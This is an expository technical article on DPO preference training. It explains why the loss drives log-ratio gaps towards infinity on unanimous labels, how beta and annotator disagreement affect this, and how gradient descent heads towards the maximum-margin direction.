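# Why preference training pushes language models towards unbounded certainty, and what limits it

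## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and four meanings of certainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text (pretraining), then train it in further stages to answer people usefully (post-training). One of these stages is preference training, which uses many comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

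Many well-known open models were trained with DPO. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. He judges that reinforcement learning does slightly better in controlled comparisons, and that developers keep using DPO because it is much simpler. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a new model, describes one epoch (one pass through the data) of a DPO variant that averages over response length.

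The DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and on some data no finite gap minimises it. People often describe this as DPO making models too certain. Whether that is true depends on which of four quantities "certain" refers to, and we need the loss formula to distinguish them.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

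A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (l for "loser"). In the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, which Rafailov and colleagues used, a person picked the better of two responses at the end of each of 170,000 dialogues. Synthetic pairs are now more common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for 125,000 of the pairs in the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 3, the developers took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model's response is always the chosen one, so these pairs contain no record of disagreement about which response is better.

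To turn labels into numbers, DPO borrows a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r, the reward, and sets

P(y_w preferred) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, about 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10. Its input here is the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1.

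### From a reward to a loss

Before DPO, developers usually fitted a reward model to the pairs and then trained the language model, here called the policy π, to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen reference policy π_ref, usually its own starting point. Formally, they looked for the policy that maximizes

average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

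This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, and the task becomes to minimize the average of log[π/(π_ref · exp(r/β))]. That would be a KL divergence too, if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum over all responses, Z(x), fixes this and leaves over only a term in log Z(x), which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

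π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 7.4 when β = 0.1, but by only about 1.5 when β = 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

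r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) drops out of the subtraction. What remains is β times

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

with the policy in training put in the place of the unknown π*. This is the log-ratio gap, and it measures how far the policy has moved the pair apart relative to the reference. The letter h comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, who write τ for β. The product m = βh is the margin, and β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a single response, which equals a Bradley-Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt. The policy's predicted probability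 that y_w beats y_l is σ(m), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that prediction, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ(βh).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rewriting loses no generality, because every reward function has an equivalent that some policy expresses in this form, and the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. However, DPO agrees with the older method only about the optimum, and the usual proof of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences.

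Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair begins at h = 0, with a prediction of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 2 needs a gap of 20, which shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of roughly 485 million. Small changes per token can add up to this shift, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the chosen response about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

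### A push that shrinks but does not stop

The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute:

∇L = −βσ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and the factor βσ(−m) sets the strength of both pushes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this factor could make the model degenerate.

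| Margin m | Predicted probability σ(m) | Loss | Weight relative to β, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At a margin of 10 the weight is about one eleven-thousandth of its starting value, but it is still positive. It stays positive however large the margin gets, so the loss on a single pair always pushes the margin wider. Only other pairs can narrow it, either because their labels conflict with this pair's or because their gradients push the same parameters the other way.

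### Four things called certainty

The first meaning of certainty is the predicted preference probability, σ(m). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as the problem of predicting this probability. The right value is often well below 1. Azar and colleagues point out that if 80% of people prefer one answer, a small set of labels may still all favour it, which makes the estimated preference 100%.

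The second is the log-ratio gap h. For a fixed β, it carries the same information as the predicted probability, but it has no upper bound. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 doubles the gap but adds less than one percentage point to the predicted probability. The gap needed for a given probability also depends on β, so a prediction of 0.99 requires a gap of about 46 when β is 0.1 and about 9 when β is 0.5.

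Concentration is how narrowly the policy spreads its probability over all the responses it could give. Researchers measure it by entropy or by how much repeated samples differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks from OLMo 3 at successive stages of training and compared their meanings. The narrowing that accompanied DPO differed greatly between two versions of the model. In the version that writes out its reasoning, supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. In the version that answers directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23 percentage points. On a few maths and code tasks, diversity rose slightly after DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the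 two versions used different pairs and the reasoning version had little diversity left to lose.

The last meaning is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence in an answer and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Zero is ideal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. This is a large effect, but the comparison covers post-training as a whole and does not isolate the effect of DPO.

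Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closer. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B, with DPO on seven benchmark tasks. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.3%, and the calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.117. But the confidence score became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one fell from 0.806 to 0.785. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to the gain in accuracy and still consider the confidence too sharp. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did much better on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.034 and a 0.879 chance of scoring a correct answer higher.

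A model's assessment of its own answers can also change after DPO. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model made fewer errors after DPO, but when checking its work it flagged about 45% of them, down from 67.8% before.

### How the four come apart

Suppose a policy has only four possible responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The chosen response is a polite sentence naming Canberra, the rejected one is a rude sentence naming Canberra, and the other two are the single words "Canberra" and "Sydney". The preference label reflects only politeness. The table shows the reference policy and two policies that training might reach, with β = 0.1.

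| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite Canberra (chosen) | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Rude Canberra (rejected) | 0.499 | 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One-word Canberra | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-word Sydney | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Log-ratio gap h | 0 | 12.4 | 51.6 |
| Predicted preference σ(βh) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.994 |
| Entropy (lower = more concentrated) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Total probability of Canberra | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

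Policy A swaps the probabilities of the two sentences, which raises the gap to 12.4 and leaves the entropy unchanged. Policy B then reduces the probability of the rude sentence to almost zero, which quadruples the gap but moves only a thousandth of the total probability. Confidence in Canberra stays at 0.7 throughout. If the answers to which the model gives 0.7 are right 70% of the time, the model is as well calibrated at the end as at the start.

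The policy can also become more concentrated while the loss stays the same. Suppose we start again from the reference, cut both sentences to a tenth of their probability and give the freed probability to "Sydney". The gap is still 0, but the policy now gives the wrong answer three times out of four. Less extreme versions of this are possible in ordinary training, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the chosen response can lose probability while the margin grows, as long as the rejected one loses more.

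So the loss directly concerns the first two quantities, the predicted preference and the gap. Xie and colleagues make much the same distinction between preference probabilities and output probabilities, but they also argue that ranking pairs accurately requires a push towards overconfidence in the preferred outputs. Policy B shows that this is not always true. A real network cannot set the probability of each response separately, so every update to a pair also shifts the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair. DPO can affect concentration and calibration through these shifts. The loss formula does not determine the size of this effect, so it has to be measured in trained models.

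## When the best fit lies at infinity, and why β does not prevent it

On a single pair, the DPO loss pushes the margin wider however wide it already is. It takes three premises to get from there to a whole dataset with no best fit:

1. Every pair carries one label, or several labels that agree.
2. The model is flexible enough to raise the margins of all the pairs together, without limit.
3. The loss on a pair, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls with every increase in its margin m and approaches zero without reaching it.

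No finite setting of a flexible model's parameters minimizes the loss. At any finite setting, every pair still contributes a little, so the total is above zero. Another setting always gives larger margins on every pair, and therefore a lower total. Statisticians say that the best fit lies at infinity, meaning that the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow.

The premise about the loss follows from calculus and holds for any logistic loss. The argument does not apply to identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with a finite target. The premises about labels and flexibility depend on the actual dataset and model, and both are sometimes false.

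### One label and ten labels

Take one prompt and two responses, and let k of n annotators prefer the first. The average loss is

−(k/n) log σ(m) − (1 − k/n) log σ(−m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(m) = k/n, or m = log[k/(n − k)], so the best prediction is the observed share of the votes.

With one win in one comparison, n − k is zero and the margin is infinite. With eight wins in ten, m = log 4, or about 1.39, so the best fit is finite. But at β = 0.1 the gap h is still 13.9, which means that the policy multiplies the reference odds between the two responses by 4¹⁰, roughly a million. A policy that started out indifferent between them will practically never write the response that two annotators in ten preferred.

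The table shows the factor by which the best-fitting policy multiplies the reference odds. With a reward difference of log 4 and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives a factor of 4¹⁰, or about one million, so a factor this large doesn't mean that training has malfunctioned. With β = 1, the factor would be 4, matching the annotators' four-to-one preference.

| Share of votes for y_w | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
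|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 1.0 million | 4 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 9 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 99 | 1.58 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

β has an enormous influence on every row except the last, where it has none. Any pair with a single label belongs in the last row.

### Why the KL penalty stops working

Azar and colleagues explain that last row by treating DPO as one case of a more general objective. The policy maximizes the average of Ψ(q) minus β times its KL divergence from the reference, where q is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to an alternative and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and the older method with a separate reward model both correspond to Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], the log-odds.

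Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds one unit to the reward difference, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.63%. The closer a preference is to 100%, the more reward each further fraction of a percentage point adds, and at 100% the reward difference is infinite.

The penalty that opposes the reward in the objective is bounded. Putting all the probability on one response y incurs a penalty of β times −log π_ref(y), which is 0.69β if the reference gives y probability 0.5 and 6.9β if it gives y probability 0.001. Increasing β makes this penalty larger, but it remains finite. Azar and colleagues therefore conclude that the regularization weakens as preferences become more deterministic, and that at full agreement the best policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β.

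When 80% of the population prefers one response, five independent labels are still unanimous about a third of the time, and ten labels about a tenth of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and one time in five it favours the less popular response, in which case the best fit is infinite certainty in the minority view. Collecting more labels on the same pair helps with this, but adding pairs from new prompts does not.

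In RLHF, the older method, a reward model trained with the logistic loss on unanimous labels also has its optimum at infinity. But Azar and colleagues point out that developers never reach it, because they regularize the reward model, which then underfits the labels. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can balance them. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

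Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the older method share an optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but they assume that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimizer. They do this to exclude rewards of plus or minus infinity, so the proof does not cover a fully flexible model trained on a dataset with one label per pair.

### Ford's condition

When a prompt has more than two responses, compared in several pairs, a pair's vote share alone no longer determines whether the best fit is finite, because one comparison can limit a reward that another raises.

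Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite Bradley-Terry fit exists if and only if, however one splits the items into two groups, each group beats the other at least once. If group A won every comparison against group B, adding a positive constant to all of A's rewards improves the fit on those comparisons and changes nothing within either group. The fit keeps improving as the constant grows, so no finite set of rewards fits best.

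Fujii (2023) notes in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* that the simplest violation is an item that has won at least once and never lost. Its estimated strength is infinite. Fujii adds that the condition may well fail in data collected without statistical control, such as click records.

Checking every split is hopeless for more than a few items. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use a graph instead. Draw an arrow from each winner to the item it beat, and find out which items lead to which others along the arrows. For any two items there are three possibilities:

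- Each leads to the other, and the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Only one leads to the other, and its fitted probability of winning is exactly 1.
- Neither leads to the other, and the data leave the probability open.

Butler and Whelan, who had sports leagues and taste tests in mind, remark that when a standard fitting routine runs out of iterations, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist. DPO on unanimous labels is a fitting routine of this kind, with a language model in place of the table of team strengths.

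In the first dataset, three responses to one prompt form a total order: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. The arrows run from a to b to c and never back, so every fitted probability is 1. If the responses have rewards of s, 0 and −s, the total loss over the three pairs falls from 2.08 at s = 0 to 0.27 at s = 2, 0.013 at s = 5 and 0.00009 at s = 10.

In the second dataset the last label is reversed, so that c beats a. The three responses now form a cycle in which each leads to both of the others, so the best fit is finite. The three margins are differences of implicit rewards taken around a loop, so they add up to zero for every possible policy. Raising one margin means lowering another, and a margin below zero adds more to the logistic loss than an equal margin above zero removes. The loss is therefore lowest when all three margins are zero, which makes the policy equal to the reference.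 Reversing one label has moved the optimum from infinity to the starting point. Adding parameters would not change this, because the margins add up to zero whatever the size of the model.

Azar and colleagues trained a policy on the ordered dataset, with three responses, one parameter for each and no prompt. They used Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Each run had 18,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs drawn with replacement from the three available. They tried several values of β, with ten random seeds for each. DPO put essentially all the probability on a for every seed and every value of β.

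The simulation demonstrates the theorem more than it tests it, because three free parameters and a strict ordering satisfy all the premises by construction. The run is also very long for such a small problem. Adam can move a parameter by roughly 0.01 per step, so 18,000 steps allow a movement of about 180, far more than a policy over three responses needs to look deterministic. The simulation shows where DPO is heading, but not how far a language model gets in one pass through its data.

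### How a large model fits every label

A language model does not have a separate parameter for every response, so labels on one prompt can get in the way of labels on another. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, work out a simplified case that shows when this happens. They consider training only the last layer of a language model. Each response then enters the calculation through a fixed list of features φ(x,y), and its log-probability is the weighted sum θ·φ(x,y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the reference makes all responses equally likely, the DPO loss on a pair becomes

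−log σ(β θ·[φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)]).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and β only scales the weights. If some θ ranks every pair correctly, so that all the margins are positive (the data are separable), then doubling θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss. This remains true however large θ gets, so the best fit is at infinity.

Suppose the only feature is length. In one pair the chosen response is ten words longer than the rejected one, and in another pair it is ten words shorter. No weight on length ranks both pairs correctly, and the best weight is zero. Now add a politeness score, on which the chosen response is one point higher in both pairs. A model that ignores length and rewards politeness ranks both pairs correctly, so the data are now separable and the weights no longer have a finite optimum.

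More features make this easier. If the difference vectors of all the pairs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, then a suitable θ can produce any set of margins, so no combination of labels can conflict. A real network's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so having billions of parameters and only a hundred thousand pairs suggests but does not prove that it can fit any combination of labels.

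Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of the result without features. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. In Ford's terms, every pair is then a league of two teams that have played one game. Each margin can vary independently, so one can minimize the loss on each pair separately, and each loss approaches its lower bound only as the margin goes to infinity. They show in Proposition 1 that the odds of the chosen over the rejected response, relative to the reference, go to infinity for every pair and every positive β.

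Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, because datasets usually contain one label per pair, or a few at most, and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs. They expect DPO to degenerate on typical preference data unless developers add other regularization.

The assumption of separate pairs is stronger than necessary, since the totally ordered dataset uses each of its responses twice and still diverges. The assumption of separate parameters matters more, because labels on different prompts could conflict only through shared parameters. Even with shared parameters, the proposition's claim about the minimizer holds for any model that can fit all the labels. It applies to a particular training run only if the run lasts long enough.

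### The reference as a fixed offset

It may seem odd that a loss with the reference policy written into it does so little to keep the policy nearby. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the margin in a way that makes the reason visible:

m = β · (policy gap − reference gap),

where the policy gap is log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) and the reference gap is the same quantity for π_ref. The reference gap is one number per pair, and it is known before training starts. It does not grow as the policy moves away, so it exerts no increasing pull backwards. Fisch and colleagues also treat the reference as a constant inside the logistic function in one of their proofs.

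An offset can matter a great deal when the optimum is finite. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response a million times more likely than the chosen one. If eight of ten votes favour the chosen response and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about a million, which cancels the offset and leaves the policy roughly indifferent. If there is only one vote and it favours the chosen response, the best policy makes those odds infinite, however large the offset, as long as it is finite.

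This is why the KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not act as a penalty in DPO's loss. The derivation uses the penalty to convert a reward into a policy, which leaves only a fixed scale factor and offset in the loss. An explicit KL penalty added to the loss would behave differently, because its value depends on the current policy.

### What β does change

β has a large effect on the path that training takes, and one pair is enough to show it. Let the reference be indifferent between the two responses, so that h is the log-odds of the policy. Treat h itself as the trained parameter and let the steps be very small, an idealization called gradient flow. With t as the number of steps times the step size, the gap grows at the rate

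dh/dt = βσ(−βh).

Multiplying both sides by β gives the rate for the margin, dm/dt = β²/(1 + e^m). Rearranging this to (1 + e^m) dm = β² dt and integrating from m = 0 gives

e^m + m = β²t + 1.

The right-hand side grows for ever, and so does m. Dividing m by β gives the gap h:

| t | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 69 | 11.5 |
| 10 million | 690 | 115 | 16.1 |

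Every column keeps rising, but the growth is logarithmic once the margin is large, so each hundredfold increase in t then adds about 4.6/β to the gap. At β = 1 that is 4.6, which can easily look like convergence in a short run. A developer who raises β from 0.1 to 1 and stops at t = 1,000 gets a gap of 6.9 instead of 21.8. The larger β has kept the policy closer to the reference, but it has only slowed the divergence. Fisch and colleagues make much the same point, that β can limit how fast the optimizer moves but not change where it ends up.

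The top row is surprising, however, because β = 0.01 is supposed to be the loosest setting but gives the smallest gap. Kruzhilov attributes this to the fact that β serves two functions at once.

β sets the preference scale. In Kruzhilov's derivation, it is the KL coefficient divided by a measure of how noisy the annotators' choices are, and only this ratio can be estimated from the preference data. When β is large, even a small gap corresponds to a strong preference, so the push on the pair fades early. β also sets the optimization scale, because it multiplies every gradient. A small β makes the push last longer but weakens it from the start. With β = 0.01, for example, training has hardly begun at t = 1,000.

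To describe where a run ends in practice, Kruzhilov assumes that movement on a pair becomes negligible once the push βσ(−βh) drops below some threshold c, which stands for noise, a decaying learning rate and limited training time. Solving for the gap gives

h = (1/β) log(β/c − 1), for β > 2c.

If β is below 2c, the push starts below the threshold and the policy stays at the reference. Above 2c, the final gap increases with β until β ≈ 4.6c, then decreases. The threshold depends on the training run, so a different learning rate or a longer schedule moves this peak, and the loss still has no optimum at any finite gap.

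Kruzhilov checked the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent, using five seeds per setting. At the first logged step, the gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest β it barely changed during training. The curve over a wider range of β had the predicted shape, which supports the theoretical model. The exact location of the peak does not add support, because Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from the same runs.

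As a remedy, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which removes the multiplier from the gradient without changing the minimizers. In the one-pair example, the equation becomes e^m + m = βt + 1, and the gaps at t = 1,000 are 218 for β = 0.01, 46 for β = 0.1 and 6.9 for β = 1. A smaller β now always means a larger gap, as most people expect. As β goes to zero, the rescaled loss approaches the straight line −h/2, whose gradient does not shrink as the gap grows. Kruzhilov found training with this limiting version less stable.

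Under Adam, β acts mostly through the preference scale, so many developers have never had reason to notice that it has two roles. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, and both contain a factor of β, which cancels. According to Kruzhilov, the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO, and fails only at values many orders of magnitude smaller.

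The loss is therefore a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. It depends only on the product of β and h, so runs with different β can reach the same loss at different values of h. Kruzhilov trained the same model on another dataset, UltraFeedback, with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, halving the learning rate for the larger β. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three.

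### When labels disagree

People do disagree, and mathematically, repeated or conflicting labels make the optimum finite. If eight votes in ten favor one response over another, the best-fitting margin is finite, and if three responses are preferred in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), the best-fitting margin between each pair is zero.

However, disagreement about some responses does not guarantee a finite fit for all of them. Suppose that annotators split evenly between a and b, and that both responses always beat c. The fit between a and b is finite, but c never beats either of them, so its fitted probability still goes to zero. Butler and Whelan call this quasi-complete separation. In a large dataset, conflicting labels on nine prompts out of ten do not directly limit the fit on the tenth. They could limit it only through shared parameters, and a flexible model can often widen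 the gaps in the unanimous pairs without changing those in the conflicting pairs.

Disagreement among annotators also has to be recorded in the data, and often it isn't. Kruzhilov, citing earlier analyses, describes the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data as noisy, with annotators who disagree, labels that are ambiguous or wrong, and pairs of responses that are similar in quality. But if only one annotator labels each pair, the dataset records a single answer and no disagreement. A flexible model can fit a wrong label just as well as a right one, so this kind of noise does not produce a finite optimum. Using several annotators per pair would produce one, unless the developers then keep only the majority label.

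Synthetic data can rule out conflict by design. In the 125,000 OLMo 3 pairs whose chosen response always came from the larger of two models, no small-model response is ever preferred to a large-model one. This is the one-sided split in Ford's condition, and generating more pairs the same way would never remove it.

Conflicting labels are most likely where several groups of people judge the same material. Ramesh and colleagues allow for datasets in which the same prompt appears for different groups, who may favour different responses. Pooling these labels can give finite margins. But they add a description of the group to each prompt so that the model can serve each group separately. This turns one disputed pair into two pairs with different prompts, and the labels for each may be unanimous.

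Between real conflict and none at all lies a large middle ground of pairs that are nearly the same but carry opposite labels. Take two pairs whose feature differences are (1, ε) and (−1, ε), where ε is some small detail that tells them apart. The first feature is useless, since the labels contradict each other on it, but a large enough weight on the second separates the pairs. Strictly speaking, the optimum is at infinity. Gradient flow from zero weights gives

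e^m + m = β²ε²t + 1,

the same equation as for one pair, slowed down by a factor of ε². With ε = 0.01, the margin takes ten thousand times as long to reach any given value. A run of ordinary length would stop close to a margin of zero, which is where a genuine conflict would have kept it.

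## Which solution gradient descent heads for

When preference data are separable, many directions in weight space rank every pair correctly, and the loss approaches zero along all of them. Two of these directions can rank a new pair in opposite orders. What the model learns therefore depends on the optimization algorithm as well as the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when plain gradient descent trains a linear model on such data, the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin over all examples as large as possible for a given length of the weight vector. The loss has no explicit term for maximizing the margin, so researchers call this tendency an implicit bias of the training algorithm.

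### The theorem

Represent each training example by a vector x_i, with the sign chosen so that the weights w get the example right when w·x_i is positive. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The data are separable, so some w makes w·x_i positive for every example.
2. The loss falls smoothly towards zero as the margin u = w·x_i grows, and for large margins its slope shrinks like e^(−u). The logistic loss behaves this way.
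3. Gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, with a fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data. It can start anywhere.

After t steps the weights are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. In the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t, so the first term still dominates.

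Among vectors whose smallest margin is at least 1, the shortest points in the maximum-margin direction. If a vector of length 1 in some direction has a smallest margin of γ, a vector in that direction needs a length of 1/γ to raise that margin to 1, so the direction with the largest γ needs the shortest vector.

The length of the weight vector grows like log t, where t is the number of training steps, and the loss falls like 1/t. For almost every dataset, the distance between the vector's current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand but this distance only halves, so the direction can still be changing long after the training curve looks flat.

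### Why the smallest margins take over

When margins are large, the gradient weights each example by about e^(−margin). Suppose the weight vector has length g and points in a direction that gives one example a margin of g and another a margin of 2g. The first example gets 2.7 times the weight of the second at g = 1, and 22,000 times at g = 10.

By then the steps consist almost entirely of the examples with the smallest margins, so the weight vector turns towards them. It stops turning when it is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of examples that tie for the smallest margin. Only the maximum-margin direction meets this condition. In preference data, the examples with positive coefficients are the support pairs.

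The logarithm has the same origin. If the smallest margins equal log t, their weight in the gradient is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and adding up steps of size 1/t gives log t again. The simplest case is the one-pair equation e^m + m = β²t + 1, whose solution approaches log(β²t).

The exponential tail is essential. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. If the slope shrank like 1/u², for instance, the first example above would get four times the weight of the second at every g, so the examples with the smallest margins would never dominate the gradient.

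### From linear models to DPO

The theorem carries over to DPO without any approximation if the policy is log-linear, as in the simplified case of Ramesh and colleagues, where the loss is a logistic regression on feature differences. If the reference has the same form, with parameters θ_ref, the normalizer is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels and leaves

m = β(θ − θ_ref)·[φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)].

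The weights of the regression are θ − θ_ref. Changing β multiplies all the examples by the same factor, which doesn't change the maximum-margin direction. The margins of the support pairs grow like log t, so their log-ratio gaps grow like (log t)/β, as in the one-pair case.

The normalizers cancel exactly only if each response is treated as a single unit. A language model normalizes its probabilities at every token, and after the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts differ too, so the normalizers no longer cancel.

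Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, take a different route that works for any network. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, a method known as the neural tangent kernel. Each pair gets the feature vector

Φ_i = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

with the gradients taken at the start of training, and its margin is approximately Φ_i·Δθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights. The loss is again a logistic regression, so if some Δθ separates the pairs, its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction for these features.

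The linear approximation also gives a useful record of the path. With very small steps, the change in the weights up to time T is

Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T) Φ_i,

where A_i(T) is the sum over time of σ(−m_i), the factor by which DPO weights pair i. Pairs that training separates early stop adding to their A_i, while the pairs that remain difficult keep adding to theirs.

This argument combines a linear approximation that is accurate while the weights are close to their starting values with a theorem about what happens as they move infinitely far away. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during the training of large models. At best, the argument applies to a middle period of training, late enough for the smallest margins to dominate but early enough for the features to have stayed roughly the same.

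### Two pairs

If two pairs have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), the same change in weight adds three times as much margin to the second pair, so the first is harder to separate. A margin of at least 1 on both requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 1/3), which is about (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to unit length. Both pairs have a margin of about 0.95 along this direction, so both are support pairs.

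Gradient descent starts in a quite different direction. At zero weights both pairs have the same factor, σ(0) = 0.5, so the first step is proportional to (1, 3), or (0.32, 0.95) at unit length. The easy pair accounts for most of the early movement. The table shows the run under gradient flow, where t is the number of steps times the step size.

| t | Loss | Margin, pair 1 | Margin, pair 2 | Direction of w | Pair 1's share of accumulated weight A |
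|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | (0.32, 0.95) | 50% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 2.07 | (0.54, 0.84) | 66% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 4.46 | (0.83, 0.56) | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 6.90 | 9.10 | (0.92, 0.40) | 87% |
| 1 million | 0.0000011 | 13.8 | 16.0 | (0.93, 0.36) | 89% |
| limit | 0 | infinite | infinite | (0.95, 0.32) | 90% |

Most of the change in direction happens by t = 10, and the rest is slow. From t = 1,000 to t = 1 million, the loss falls a thousandfold, while the second component falls only from 0.40 to 0.36.

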